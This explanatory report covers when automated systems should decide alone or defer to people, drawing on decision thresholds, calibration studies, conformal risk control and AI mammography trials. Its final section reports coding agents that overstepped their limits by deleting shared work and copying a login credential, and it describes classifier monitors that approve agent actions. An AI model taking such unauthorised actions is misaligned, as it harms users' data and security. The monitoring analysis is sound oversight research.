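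*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to software that offers help. Horvitz's prototype at Microsoft, LookOut, read each email that a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: acting or not acting, when the user wants the help or doesn't. The software should act when the probability that the user wants help is above a threshold, *p\**, at which acting and doing nothing have the same expected value. If *a* is the benefit of acting when the user wants it and *b* the harm of acting when the user doesn't, both compared with doing nothing, then *p\** = *b*/(*a* + *b*). For example, if an unwanted appointment does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good, LookOut should act only if it estimates a probability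 above 80 percent.

Horvitz's middle option was to ask the user. Asking is usually less of a nuisance than creating an unwanted appointment, but less useful than creating a wanted one without asking. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 whether or not the user wants the appointment. Acting is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 otherwise, while doing nothing is worth 0.3 if the user wants it and 1 otherwise. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 29 percent, ask if it is between 29 and 80 percent, and act if it is above 80 percent. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because the user then loses more if the software does nothing.

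LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz observed that any such threshold implies a set of values, even if nobody has worked them out. Calculating those values is a way to check a threshold that someone chose by feel. Suppose the company lets its agent run commands without asking when the chance of error is at most 1 in 100, a question costs 5 euros, and the engineer catches 90 percent of errors. This threshold implies that a wrong command costs at most about 560 euros. If the actual cost is 10,000 euros, the threshold is far too loose.

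Reviewers are less reliable than LookOut's users, who could be expected to know whether they wanted a meeting. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) accounts for unreliable answers. Its simulated robot has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong repair adds 10 to that, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The person's answer is right 80 percent of the time, unhelpful 15 percent and wrong 5 percent. With these values, the robot should ask if its diagnosis is less than about 59 percent likely to be right. When the diagnosis is 40 percent likely to be right, the expected penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80 percent, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. If the penalty for a question is 1 unit, the threshold rises to 82 percent, and if it is 10, the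 robot should never ask.

When the researchers gave open vision-language models this choice, the models did not change how often they asked in response to a fourfold change in the cost of a question. Their diagnoses were just as insensitive to the evidence. In three of the six combinations of model and task checked, moving the option "cannot be determined" from last to first in the list cut refusals from 78–100 percent to 0–6 percent. These were fairly small models, and larger ones may do better. Still, asking a single question raised accuracy from no better than always guessing the most common cause to between 70 and 81 percent. Pathak and Krishna conclude that, for now, the decision to ask should depend on measured accuracy and stated costs instead of the model's confidence.

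For some failures, the robot also had a better source of information than its camera. When an object slipped from its grip, a simple classifier could identify the cause from the robot's force sensors 99 percent of the time, but no method using images got above 55 percent. A system that can easily consult another source should consider that option before it interrupts anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how long an agent should keep searching on its own. In its example, the agent should ask at once when *c*, the penalty for asking a question, is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. In practice, *c* also depends on how busy the reviewer is, because a question to someone with forty cases waiting delays all forty.

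### Choosing which cases the system decides alone

To apply the rule case by case, the organisation needs a score that separates likely errors from unlikely ones, not just an average error rate. Suppose an insurer's software has proposed a decision on each of 1,000 old claims and given each proposal a confidence score. The insurer sorts the proposals by confidence and checks them against the correct outcomes.

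| Claims decided alone, most confident first | Errors among them | Error rate | Error rate in the last group added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 2% |
| 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 20% |

Researchers call this case-by-case automation selective prediction. The first and third columns give the curve of error against coverage. A steep curve is good because it means the score has placed most of the errors at the end of the list. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would be about 6 percent at every level of coverage.

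Suppose that an error costs this insurer 1,000 euros, a review costs 20 and handlers catch half of the errors. The software may decide a claim alone if its chance of error on that claim is below 4 percent. This threshold applies to each claim added, because an average over easier claims can hide a bad one. At a coverage of 80 percent, the average error rate is 2.5 percent, but the last 200 claims added have an error rate of 7 percent. Reviewing those 200 would cost 4,000 euros and prevent about 7,000 euros of losses, so the insurer should let the software decide only the first 600 alone.

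### How well calibrated language models are

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. The gap depended on difficulty, and on easy questions the models tended to be underconfident. One test asked them to guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the correct age. On the hardest version, they stated 34 percent when the true probability was about 10 percent.

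Some newer models are much better, at least on multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions and computed each model's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A perfect score is 0, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 percent would expect to score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models in the test.

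Good results on short questions don't carry over to harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving. Of these, 87 proved to be well-posed and still open. The model's average forecast for those 87 was 62 percent, but it resolved only nine (10 percent). Its forecasts were still somewhat informative, since it resolved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more and 5 of the other 70. The gap may be a different size in routine reviews, because here the model chose the problems itself and forecast its success before starting work, rather than judging a finished answer.

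The difference between ranking and calibration matters because the insurer can correct a miscalibrated score but can't use one that is unrelated to the errors. If claims that the software scores at 95 percent turn out to be right 80 percent of the time, the insurer can read "95" as "80". *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found the worse problem, poor ranking, in five of six frontier models on a task about guessing an author's age. Their confidence was either unrelated to whether their answers were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong.

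Stated confidence is also coarse. In the test by Michael and colleagues, models without extended reasoning gave rounded figures in 91 percent of their answers on ages at death. If a model reports "99 percent" for every easy case, its confidence can't distinguish commands that fail once in 100 from those that fail once in 1,800. For high-stakes actions, an organisation should therefore estimate *p* from its own count of errors on similar cases, and use the model's confidence at most to sort those cases.

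### Learning to defer

A person may find a case just as hard as an AI system does, so a low confidence score is not always a reason to hand the case over. Learning to defer trains a system to compare its own chance of being right with the person's. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), one part of the system predicts the answer and another, the rejector, decides whether to use that prediction or defer to the expert. When all errors are equally serious, the best rejector defers if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. If software is 70 percent likely to be right about a theft claim and handlers get such claims right 60 percent of the time, the software should keep the claim. If it is 95 percent likely to be right about a flood claim and handlers are right 99 percent of the time, it should pass the claim on, provided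 the handlers' time costs little.

Training the model and the rejector together also lets a simple model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of two groups of cases, with an expert who makes no errors on the larger group. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may classify neither accurately. With joint training, the model can learn the smaller group while the rejector sends the larger one to the expert.

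The training data must include people's own decisions on cases with known answers, and most versions assume that a person's accuracy never changes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of cancer-free images they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. A tired reviewer like this raises more false alarms, which corresponds to a higher *f* in the formula. Mou and colleagues' system tracks the expert's recent accuracy and defers less when it drops. The system beat standard learning to defer in experiments with simulated experts. However, it measures the expert's accuracy only on the cases it sends her, so if it stops sending her cases, it can't detect that her accuracy has recovered.

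### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses labelled past cases to set the cutoff so that the expected loss stays within a chosen limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced the method, and *CARE* (2026) applies it to false statements in medical summaries. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an AI agent that operates a phone. A separate model gives each proposed tap or swipe a risk score between 0 and 1. The agent performs actions that score at or below the cutoff. The others go to a second model, which can stop the action, send the agent back to reconsider, or ask the user to confirm.

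To find the cutoff, the developer takes *n* past actions with known outcomes. For each possible cutoff, the developer counts the harmful actions that would have gone through, adds one and divides by *n* + 1. Adding one allows for the possibility that the next action is harmful. The developer then uses the highest cutoff that keeps the result within the budget. With 999 past actions and a budget of 1 percent, the cutoff may let through at most nine harmful actions. A budget of one in 1,800 would require at least 1,799 past actions, even if the cutoff let through no harmful ones.

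The guarantee holds even if the risk scores are poor, though the cutoff then ends up so low that the agent stops at nearly everything. It does require exchangeability, which roughly means that the new case could have appeared anywhere among the old ones. The loss must also have an upper limit and, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains, must never increase as the cutoff becomes more cautious. The guarantee covers only the average, so an overall harm rate of 1 percent could mean 0.5 percent for 95 percent of customers and 10.5 percent for the rest.

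The budget limits the harmful actions that the agent performs on its own, as an average share of all the actions it proposes. This is a weaker guarantee than the one Feng, Du and colleagues describe when they write that a budget of 0.01 ensures that on average no more than 1 percent of autonomous actions are harmful. If the agent performs only a fifth of its proposals on its own, harmful actions equal to 1 percent of all proposals can make up 5 percent of its autonomous actions.

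Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, separate these two measures. The first, marginal deployment risk, suits an organisation with a fixed limit on total harm. The second, selective deployment risk, is the average risk per case that the machine decides, which matters more to the people whose cases it decided. Selective risk is harder to control because the error rate among those cases can fall as well as rise when the cutoff loosens. The standard method "can fail arbitrarily badly" for losses that behave this way, according to Angelopoulos (2026) in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) adds that selecting cases disrupts exchangeability. All three papers offer methods for the selective setting, but a buyer should still ask which of the two risks a product's guarantee covers.

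### Where the calculation breaks down

All of these methods rely on past cases, so they can fail when new ones look different. One of Pathak and Krishna's classifiers was 99.8 percent accurate at identifying why a robot had failed to place an object. Its accuracy fell to 60.5 percent on camera angles it had not seen in training, because it had learned where a container sat in the picture. To adjust for changes, *CORA* gives more weight to past cases from the apps that people now use most, but this can't help with an app that is missing from those cases.

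A higher cutoff also does little about confident errors. Suppose one claim in 500 has a forged invoice that looks ordinary to the software. Raising the cutoff from 98 to 99.9 percent would send many honest claims to handlers, but the software would still pay most of the forged ones. Khaitan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in mathematics, where the model repeatedly treated a plausible first step as a full proof. An organisation can find such errors only if it also checks some cases that the system scored as safe.

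Expected cost also doesn't show whether errors are likely to occur together. Suppose an agent acts on 5,000 cases with an error rate of one in 1,800 and a loss of 10,000 euros per error. If the errors are independent, the company can expect about three of them, costing some 28,000 euros. If instead there is a one in 1,800 chance that a faulty update makes all 5,000 actions wrong, the expected cost is the same, but the company could lose 50 million euros. A company that such a loss would bankrupt should not treat the two situations as equal, although the formula does. Asking about one case also gives someone a chance to stop the rest, so it is worth more than a single-case calculation shows. Limiting how many actions the agent may take before someone checks a sample also caps the loss.

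The loss *L* may itself be a guess. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that cost information is usually unknown in practice, and there is no agreed price for a missed tumour or a family wrongly denied benefits. It helps to try a range of values. If a question costs 5 euros and catches 90 percent of errors, a system should ask when it errs more than once in 180 cases at a loss of 1,000 euros per error, or more than once in 180,000 cases at a loss of a million. A system that errs once in 50 cases should therefore ask at either price. For one that errs once in 5,000 cases, the answer depends on the price chosen, and some people object to putting a price on such harms at all.

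The formula also doesn't specify whose losses count. In LookOut, the person who suffered from a bad guess could change the thresholds, but in an insurance claim, the insurer sets the threshold and the policyholder bears much of the harm. If the insurer wrongly declines a valid claim for 4,000 euros, it keeps the money and may lose a few hundred euros in handling complaints. If it counts only its own gains and losses, it gains from the error and has no reason to pay for review at any error rate. If it counts the policyholder's loss of 4,000 euros, and a review costs 20 euros and catches half of the errors, the software may decline claims without review only if it is wrong less than once in 100.

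## What happened when part of a medical review was handed to a machine?

Breast cancer screening has produced some of the largest trials in which a machine took over part of a review. In most European programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. This double reading is more accurate than a single reading but takes about twice the work.

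Most of that work goes into scans that show no cancer. The Norwegian programme invites about 680,000 women every two years. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that the programme recalled 3.2 percent of the women it screened in 2024 and found cancer in 0.63 percent. The median reading took 25 seconds. Experienced readers are also scarce, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries find double reading hard to sustain.

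Screening suits a trial because researchers can measure the result. A biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer, and many missed cancers appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. But not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 31 percent. Double reading is also an imperfect standard to compare a machine with. The German programme detected only about 70 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

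### MASAI: one reader instead of two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with Transpara, an AI system that scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

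The main question was whether screening with AI support would miss more cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Their non-inferiority margin of 20 percent set the limit at 1.2 times the standard rate. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper bound was just inside the limit. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents this as a 12 percent reduction, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. The results make a large increase in interval cancers unlikely but don't establish a decrease.

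Sensitivity, measured here as the share of cancers found at screening rather than between screenings, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. With AI, radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do.

However, a person still read every scan. The machine's risk score determined only whether a second person would read it too, so a cancer scored as low risk still had one trained reader who might notice it. MASAI is good evidence for replacing the second reader on most scans, but it can't show what happens when no person reads a scan.

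The 44 percent also overstates how much time a hospital would gain. Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading screening mammograms takes 9 percent of radiologists' working time at Norwegian breast centres, because they also examine women with symptoms and do other work. Replacing one of the two readers on every scan would free 4.5 percent of their time. Each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, so if recalls rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, the extra assessments would take more time than replacing the reader had saved.

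### AITIC: scans that nobody read

The Spanish trial AITIC, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, tested a bigger change. It included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who attended routine screening in Córdoba. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the researchers judged every examination in two ways. In the first, two radiologists read it without AI. In the second, the AI system Transpara scored it. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 were classed as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read those that scored 8 to 10.

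Because each woman served as her own comparison, differences between groups of women can't explain the results.

| | Double reading without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

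The AI strategy cut reading by 63.6 percent and found significantly more cancers. It also raised recalls by 14.8 percent, well beyond the researchers' 5 percent margin, so it failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, says that recalls passed, but a 14.8 percent rise exceeds the margin.) The programme would recall roughly 220 more women and find 30 more cancers.

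Based on the Norwegian estimates of one minute per reading and one hour per recall, the AI strategy saves about 660 hours of reading, but those recalls add about 220 hours of assessments.

Of the 198 cancers that standard reading found, 11 (5.6 percent) were in examinations the machine had cleared alone, a larger share than older records had suggested. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* applied a similar rule to 99,489 past Norwegian examinations. Leaving those with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have cut reading by 70.8 percent and missed 21 of 688 screen-detected cancers, or 3.1 percent. Leaving only scores of 1 to 5 unread would have cut reading by 55.4 percent and missed 15. Examinations with scores of 6 and 7 therefore contained about one such cancer in 2,500, compared with one in 3,700 among those with lower scores.

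### Does the net gain answer the women who were missed?

The two strategies in Córdoba found 252 cancers in total. Both found 174, only the AI strategy found 54, and only standard reading found the other 24. Under the AI strategy, the machine had cleared 11 of those 24 without a radiologist reading the scans, and radiologists had read the scans for the other 13 but not flagged them. A programme that used only the AI strategy would have missed all 24.

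The argument for accepting this trade is that, before her mammogram, a woman doesn't know whether any cancer she has would be one of the 24 or one of the 54. Standard reading found 79 percent of the 252 cancers and the AI strategy found 90 percent, so she has a good reason to prefer the AI strategy. A programme that kept standard reading to protect the 24 would miss the 54, and those women could make the same complaint. Double reading by people has always missed some cancers too, and programmes defend it by its overall results.

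This argument compares two overall strategies, however, and the AI strategy made two changes at once. AI helped radiologists read the more suspicious scans, and it cleared the rest without a radiologist. All 54 extra cancers came from scans that radiologists read, since clearing a scan can't find a cancer. Leaving scans unread saved time but missed up to 11 cancers. A programme could keep the AI support and also have one radiologist read the low-risk scans, as in MASAI. It might then find most of the 11 missed cancers while still finding the 54 extra ones, unless radiologists found more partly because they had fewer scans to read.

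So the case for leaving scans unread has to rest on the time saved. Standard reading of the 19,917 low-risk examinations took 39,834 readings and found 11 cancers, or about 3,600 readings per cancer. The other examinations took about 120 readings per cancer. At one minute per reading, that is 60 hours of a radiologist's time per cancer for the low-risk scans and two hours for the others. If radiologists would spend those 60 hours on women who are waiting for someone to examine a lump, leaving the scans unread may well do more good. In HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), Gommers makes a similar case for MASAI, saying that less reading might shorten waiting times. If the hospital instead employs fewer radiologists, the women with the 11 cancers are worse off for a saving that mostly benefits others.

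The argument is also weaker if some women can know in advance that they will do worse. Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which combine X-rays from several angles into a layered image. The workload figures for each type of scan imply that standard reading found a cancer in about one in 1,000 of the unread tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one in 5,400 of the unread ordinary mammograms. Overall detection in the tomosynthesis group stayed about the same, so these women had most of the losses from unread scans and little of the gain. A woman who knows which machine her clinic uses could reasonably object.

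Eleven cases are too few to settle the point. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) describe a more reassuring Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations. Triage by AI could have cut reading by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of screen-detected cancers. But *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, notes that few studies have tested AI on tomosynthesis. Until there are more, a cautious programme could leave only ordinary mammograms unread. In Córdoba, that would have kept more than half of the saving and avoided nine of the 11 misses.

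A programme that stops reading scans also has trouble finding out which cancers it misses. The Spanish researchers know of the 11 cancers only because radiologists read the same scans in parallel. Without that reading, a missed cancer might have gone unnoticed until a lump appeared or the woman had her next mammogram two years later.

### PRAIM: a tag and a warning

PRAIM, a German study, added AI to breast cancer screening without removing any readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of women. For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist read the scans with an AI system. For the other 201,079, two radiologists read the scans without it. The system, from the Berlin company Vara, labelled about 57 percent of all scans as normal and 1.5 percent as highly suspicious,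 and left the rest unlabelled.

The normal tag appeared in the radiologist's worklist before she read the scan. The warning, called a safety net in the study, appeared only after she had read the scan unaided and judged it unsuspicious. The software then showed her the area she might have missed, and she could change her verdict or keep it. Showing the warning after her own reading should reduce anchoring.

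Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12 percent of all cancers in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim may be too strong, since the second radiologist could have caught some of them. It is also unclear how many of the rejected warnings were for actual cancers.

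The larger German study also found more cancers with AI. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Recalls were slightly lower with AI, and no scan was left unread.

The radiologists chose when to use the system, which makes the comparison less reliable than MASAI's. Some used the AI software to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the others. This put more of the cancers in the comparison group, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis. They adjusted for which radiologists read the scans and what the AI predicted, which a randomised trial would not have needed, and the result held up in several further checks.

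Readers found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans tagged normal, or about one in 5,800. This is close to the figure for unread ordinary mammograms in Córdoba, although the two studies used different software and thresholds. The tag may have affected the readers. They found one cancer per 7,700 normal-tagged scans when they used the AI software and one per 4,300 when they didn't. The numbers are small and the radiologists chose which scans to read with AI, but the difference is what one would expect if the tag made them look less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on normal-tagged scans, compared with 30 on scans without a tag or warning.

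The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans. Detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than with standard reading, and recalls 15 percent lower. The calculation could subtract only the cancers that radiologists had found in those scans. If the tag led them to overlook others, the calculation understates how many detections would be lost by leaving the scans unread.

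### Objections to the trials

Tiffany Yu and Hannah Milch, radiologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, helped write a recent review of AI and interval cancers. Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026) quotes Milch as saying the field needs "prospective evidence showing that AI actually changes patient outcomes". MASAI partly meets this need, because it followed women for interval cancers over two years, but it did not measure deaths. AITIC can't compare even interval cancers, because every woman had both kinds of reading and no group's care depended on the AI strategy alone. A trial could take many years to detect a difference in deaths, and by then the software it tested would be out of date. Interval cancers are a reasonable substitute when deciding whether to start using AI, provided the programme keeps counting them afterwards.

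A higher detection rate may also reflect overdiagnosis, which means detecting cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may or may not become invasive. In PRAIM, radiologists using AI found 1.4 such cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. In AITIC, invasive cancers rose by 10 percent and in situ cancers by 35 percent, which implies that nearly half of the net gain of 30 cancers was in situ. Weighing the 54 cancers against the 24 as if all were equally important may therefore overstate the benefit.

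MASAI's results are more encouraging, but not conclusive. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026, argues that most of the extra cancers found with AI were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. The detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. But while AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, it reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Screening may have found them a round early, which could spare some women harsher treatment, or some may never have caused harm. Later rounds should help distinguish these possibilities, because if AI only found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer at its next screening.

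It is also uncertain how well the results apply elsewhere. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona with no declared conflicts of interest, told Science Media Centre Spain that MASAI took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. He also noted that no data on race or ethnicity were recorded. PRAIM addresses some of these limitations because it included 12 sites and machines from five manufacturers, but all the sites were in Germany.

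Even on the same machines, a software update can change the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one commercial system on Norwegian scans. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1 percent of screen-detected cancers, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. The newer version is better, but a cutoff of 7 no longer divides the scans in quite the same way, so a hospital that updates its software has to check again how many cancers fall below the cutoff.

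Many of the researchers also have ties to the companies whose products they tested. HealthDay reports that two of MASAI's authors disclosed links to the drug or medical technology industry. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) lists Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz, one of AITIC's five authors, as affiliated with ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara. PRAIM's second author, Stefan Bunk, is Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer. These ties could affect which cutoffs and comparisons a study uses, and how favourably it describes the outcome. They are less likely to affect a count of biopsy-confirmed cancers in a randomised trial. MASAI was such a trial, registered its plan and was funded by Swedish public and charitable bodies. The ties are therefore less of a concern for MASAI than for AITIC's cutoff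 of 7, which no independent group has yet tested prospectively.

### Where regulators stand

Regulators allowed a machine to diagnose an eye disease alone much earlier. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. The system is used in primary care, and no clinician interprets the result. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

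IDx-DR has a wider role than the AI in AITIC because it decides on both positive and negative results, while the breast system cleared only scans it scored as low risk. A family doctor's practice usually has no specialist to read retinal photographs, so IDx-DR can offer an examination that some patients would otherwise have to travel for or go without. In a European breast screening programme, two specialists already read each scan. IDx-DR therefore has to be better than a delayed or missing examination, while anyone using the breast system has to justify removing specialist review that already works.

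In September 2026, Europe moved closer to the retinal model when Vara obtained a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The certificate covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist must read each of the remaining scans. The Next Web points out that PRAIM, the main study Vara cites, tested double reading supported by AI, not this use. PRAIM's calculation about unread scans is closer to this use, but it was a simulation.

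Vara attributes the certification mainly to its monitoring system, ATMON. According to the company, ATMON tracks changes in equipment, cancer detection and recalls at each site, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if the figures go outside set limits. ATMON could detect a faulty update that suddenly changes how many scans the software clears. It would be slower to detect a small rise in missed cancers, because these become known only when the women are later diagnosed. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* addresses the related problem of estimating such losses.

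The certificate allows programmes to buy the product but doesn't require them to use it, and Vara itself expects no immediate change. European guidelines still recommend double reading, and whether a programme may leave scans unread depends on national guidelines.

The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI in the public breast screening programme, the researcher Clarisse de Vries says in Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. A randomised trial called EDITH is meant to provide better evidence. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, the plan is to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres and compare the costs of using AI as the second reader or for triage.

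American rules leave less room for unread mammograms. The FDA lists interpretation by qualified physicians among the requirements of the country's mammography law. The word "triage" can mislead, because American products sold for triage typically change the order in which radiologists read scans. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Platform for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Hall, 2026) describes one that flags scans for earlier attention. If it misses a cancer, a radiologist still reads the scan, but later.

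## What happened when a second model took over approval of coding agents' actions?

Over a few months in 2026, software companies let a second AI model take over approval of actions by coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The companies relied mostly on tests that they ran or paid for themselves. Breast screening programmes have moved slowly towards a comparable change, in which no person reads some scans, and only after trials with tens of thousands of women.

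A programmer might ask such an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on the programmer's computer until the test passes. Most commands are harmless, but the same access lets an agent delete a database or publish a password. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted work stored on a shared server. Another copied an engineer's login credential to a computing cluster. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, because the agents were trying to help but did more than the users wanted.

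Until 2026, a user could approve risky commands one at a time or switch approval off and let the agent run anything. A sandbox, which walls the agent off from the network and most of the computer, was safer than switching approval off, but many ordinary tasks need something outside it. Approving commands one at a time took a lot of clicking. *Aegis OS* (2026) examined logs of 52 real sessions with coding agents and calculated that, even with an ordinary list of pre-approved commands, the software would have interrupted the user on 28.5 percent of the agents' actions, or about 150 times per session.

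### What users did with the prompts

When Anthropic introduced its alternative in March 2026, users were accepting 93 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39 percent of plans, in which the agent describes a whole job before starting it.

As with the claims handler, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people were careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 percent of the actions it reviews. The contrast with plans hints at carelessness, but users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while few people have strong preferences about how an agent lists the files in a folder.

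Users' settings are better evidence, because they show how many people had stopped checking altogether. For these people, the alternative to a machine reviewer was no review. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands through without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5 percent who allowed any command, and another 43 percent whose rules were broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had also written overly broad rules of this kind.

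### How a second model takes over

Anthropic's replacement is called auto mode. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same code. Auto mode handles the agent's actions in this order:

1. Fixed rules pass the actions that Anthropic considers safe. The agent may read files and search them, and it may edit files inside the project, since the project's stored history lets the user inspect and undo those edits.
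2. A separate model, the classifier, judges everything else before it runs. It considers what damage the action could do and whether the user authorised it. If the agent tries to delete a batch of branches on the shared server, the classifier should refuse, because the request was vague and the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.
3. The refusal goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way, without trying to get around the block.
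4. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended, it stops.

OpenAI released a similar system for Codex, Auto-review, in April 2026. The main difference is that Codex works inside a sandbox, and Auto-review judges only requests to act outside it. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the system as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions.

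| | Auto mode (Anthropic) | Auto-review (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without review | Reading, and edits inside the project | Whatever the sandbox allows |
| Reviewer | A classifier with a fast and a slow stage | A separate Codex agent |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| Limit on refusals | Three in a row, or 20 in a session | Three in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews |

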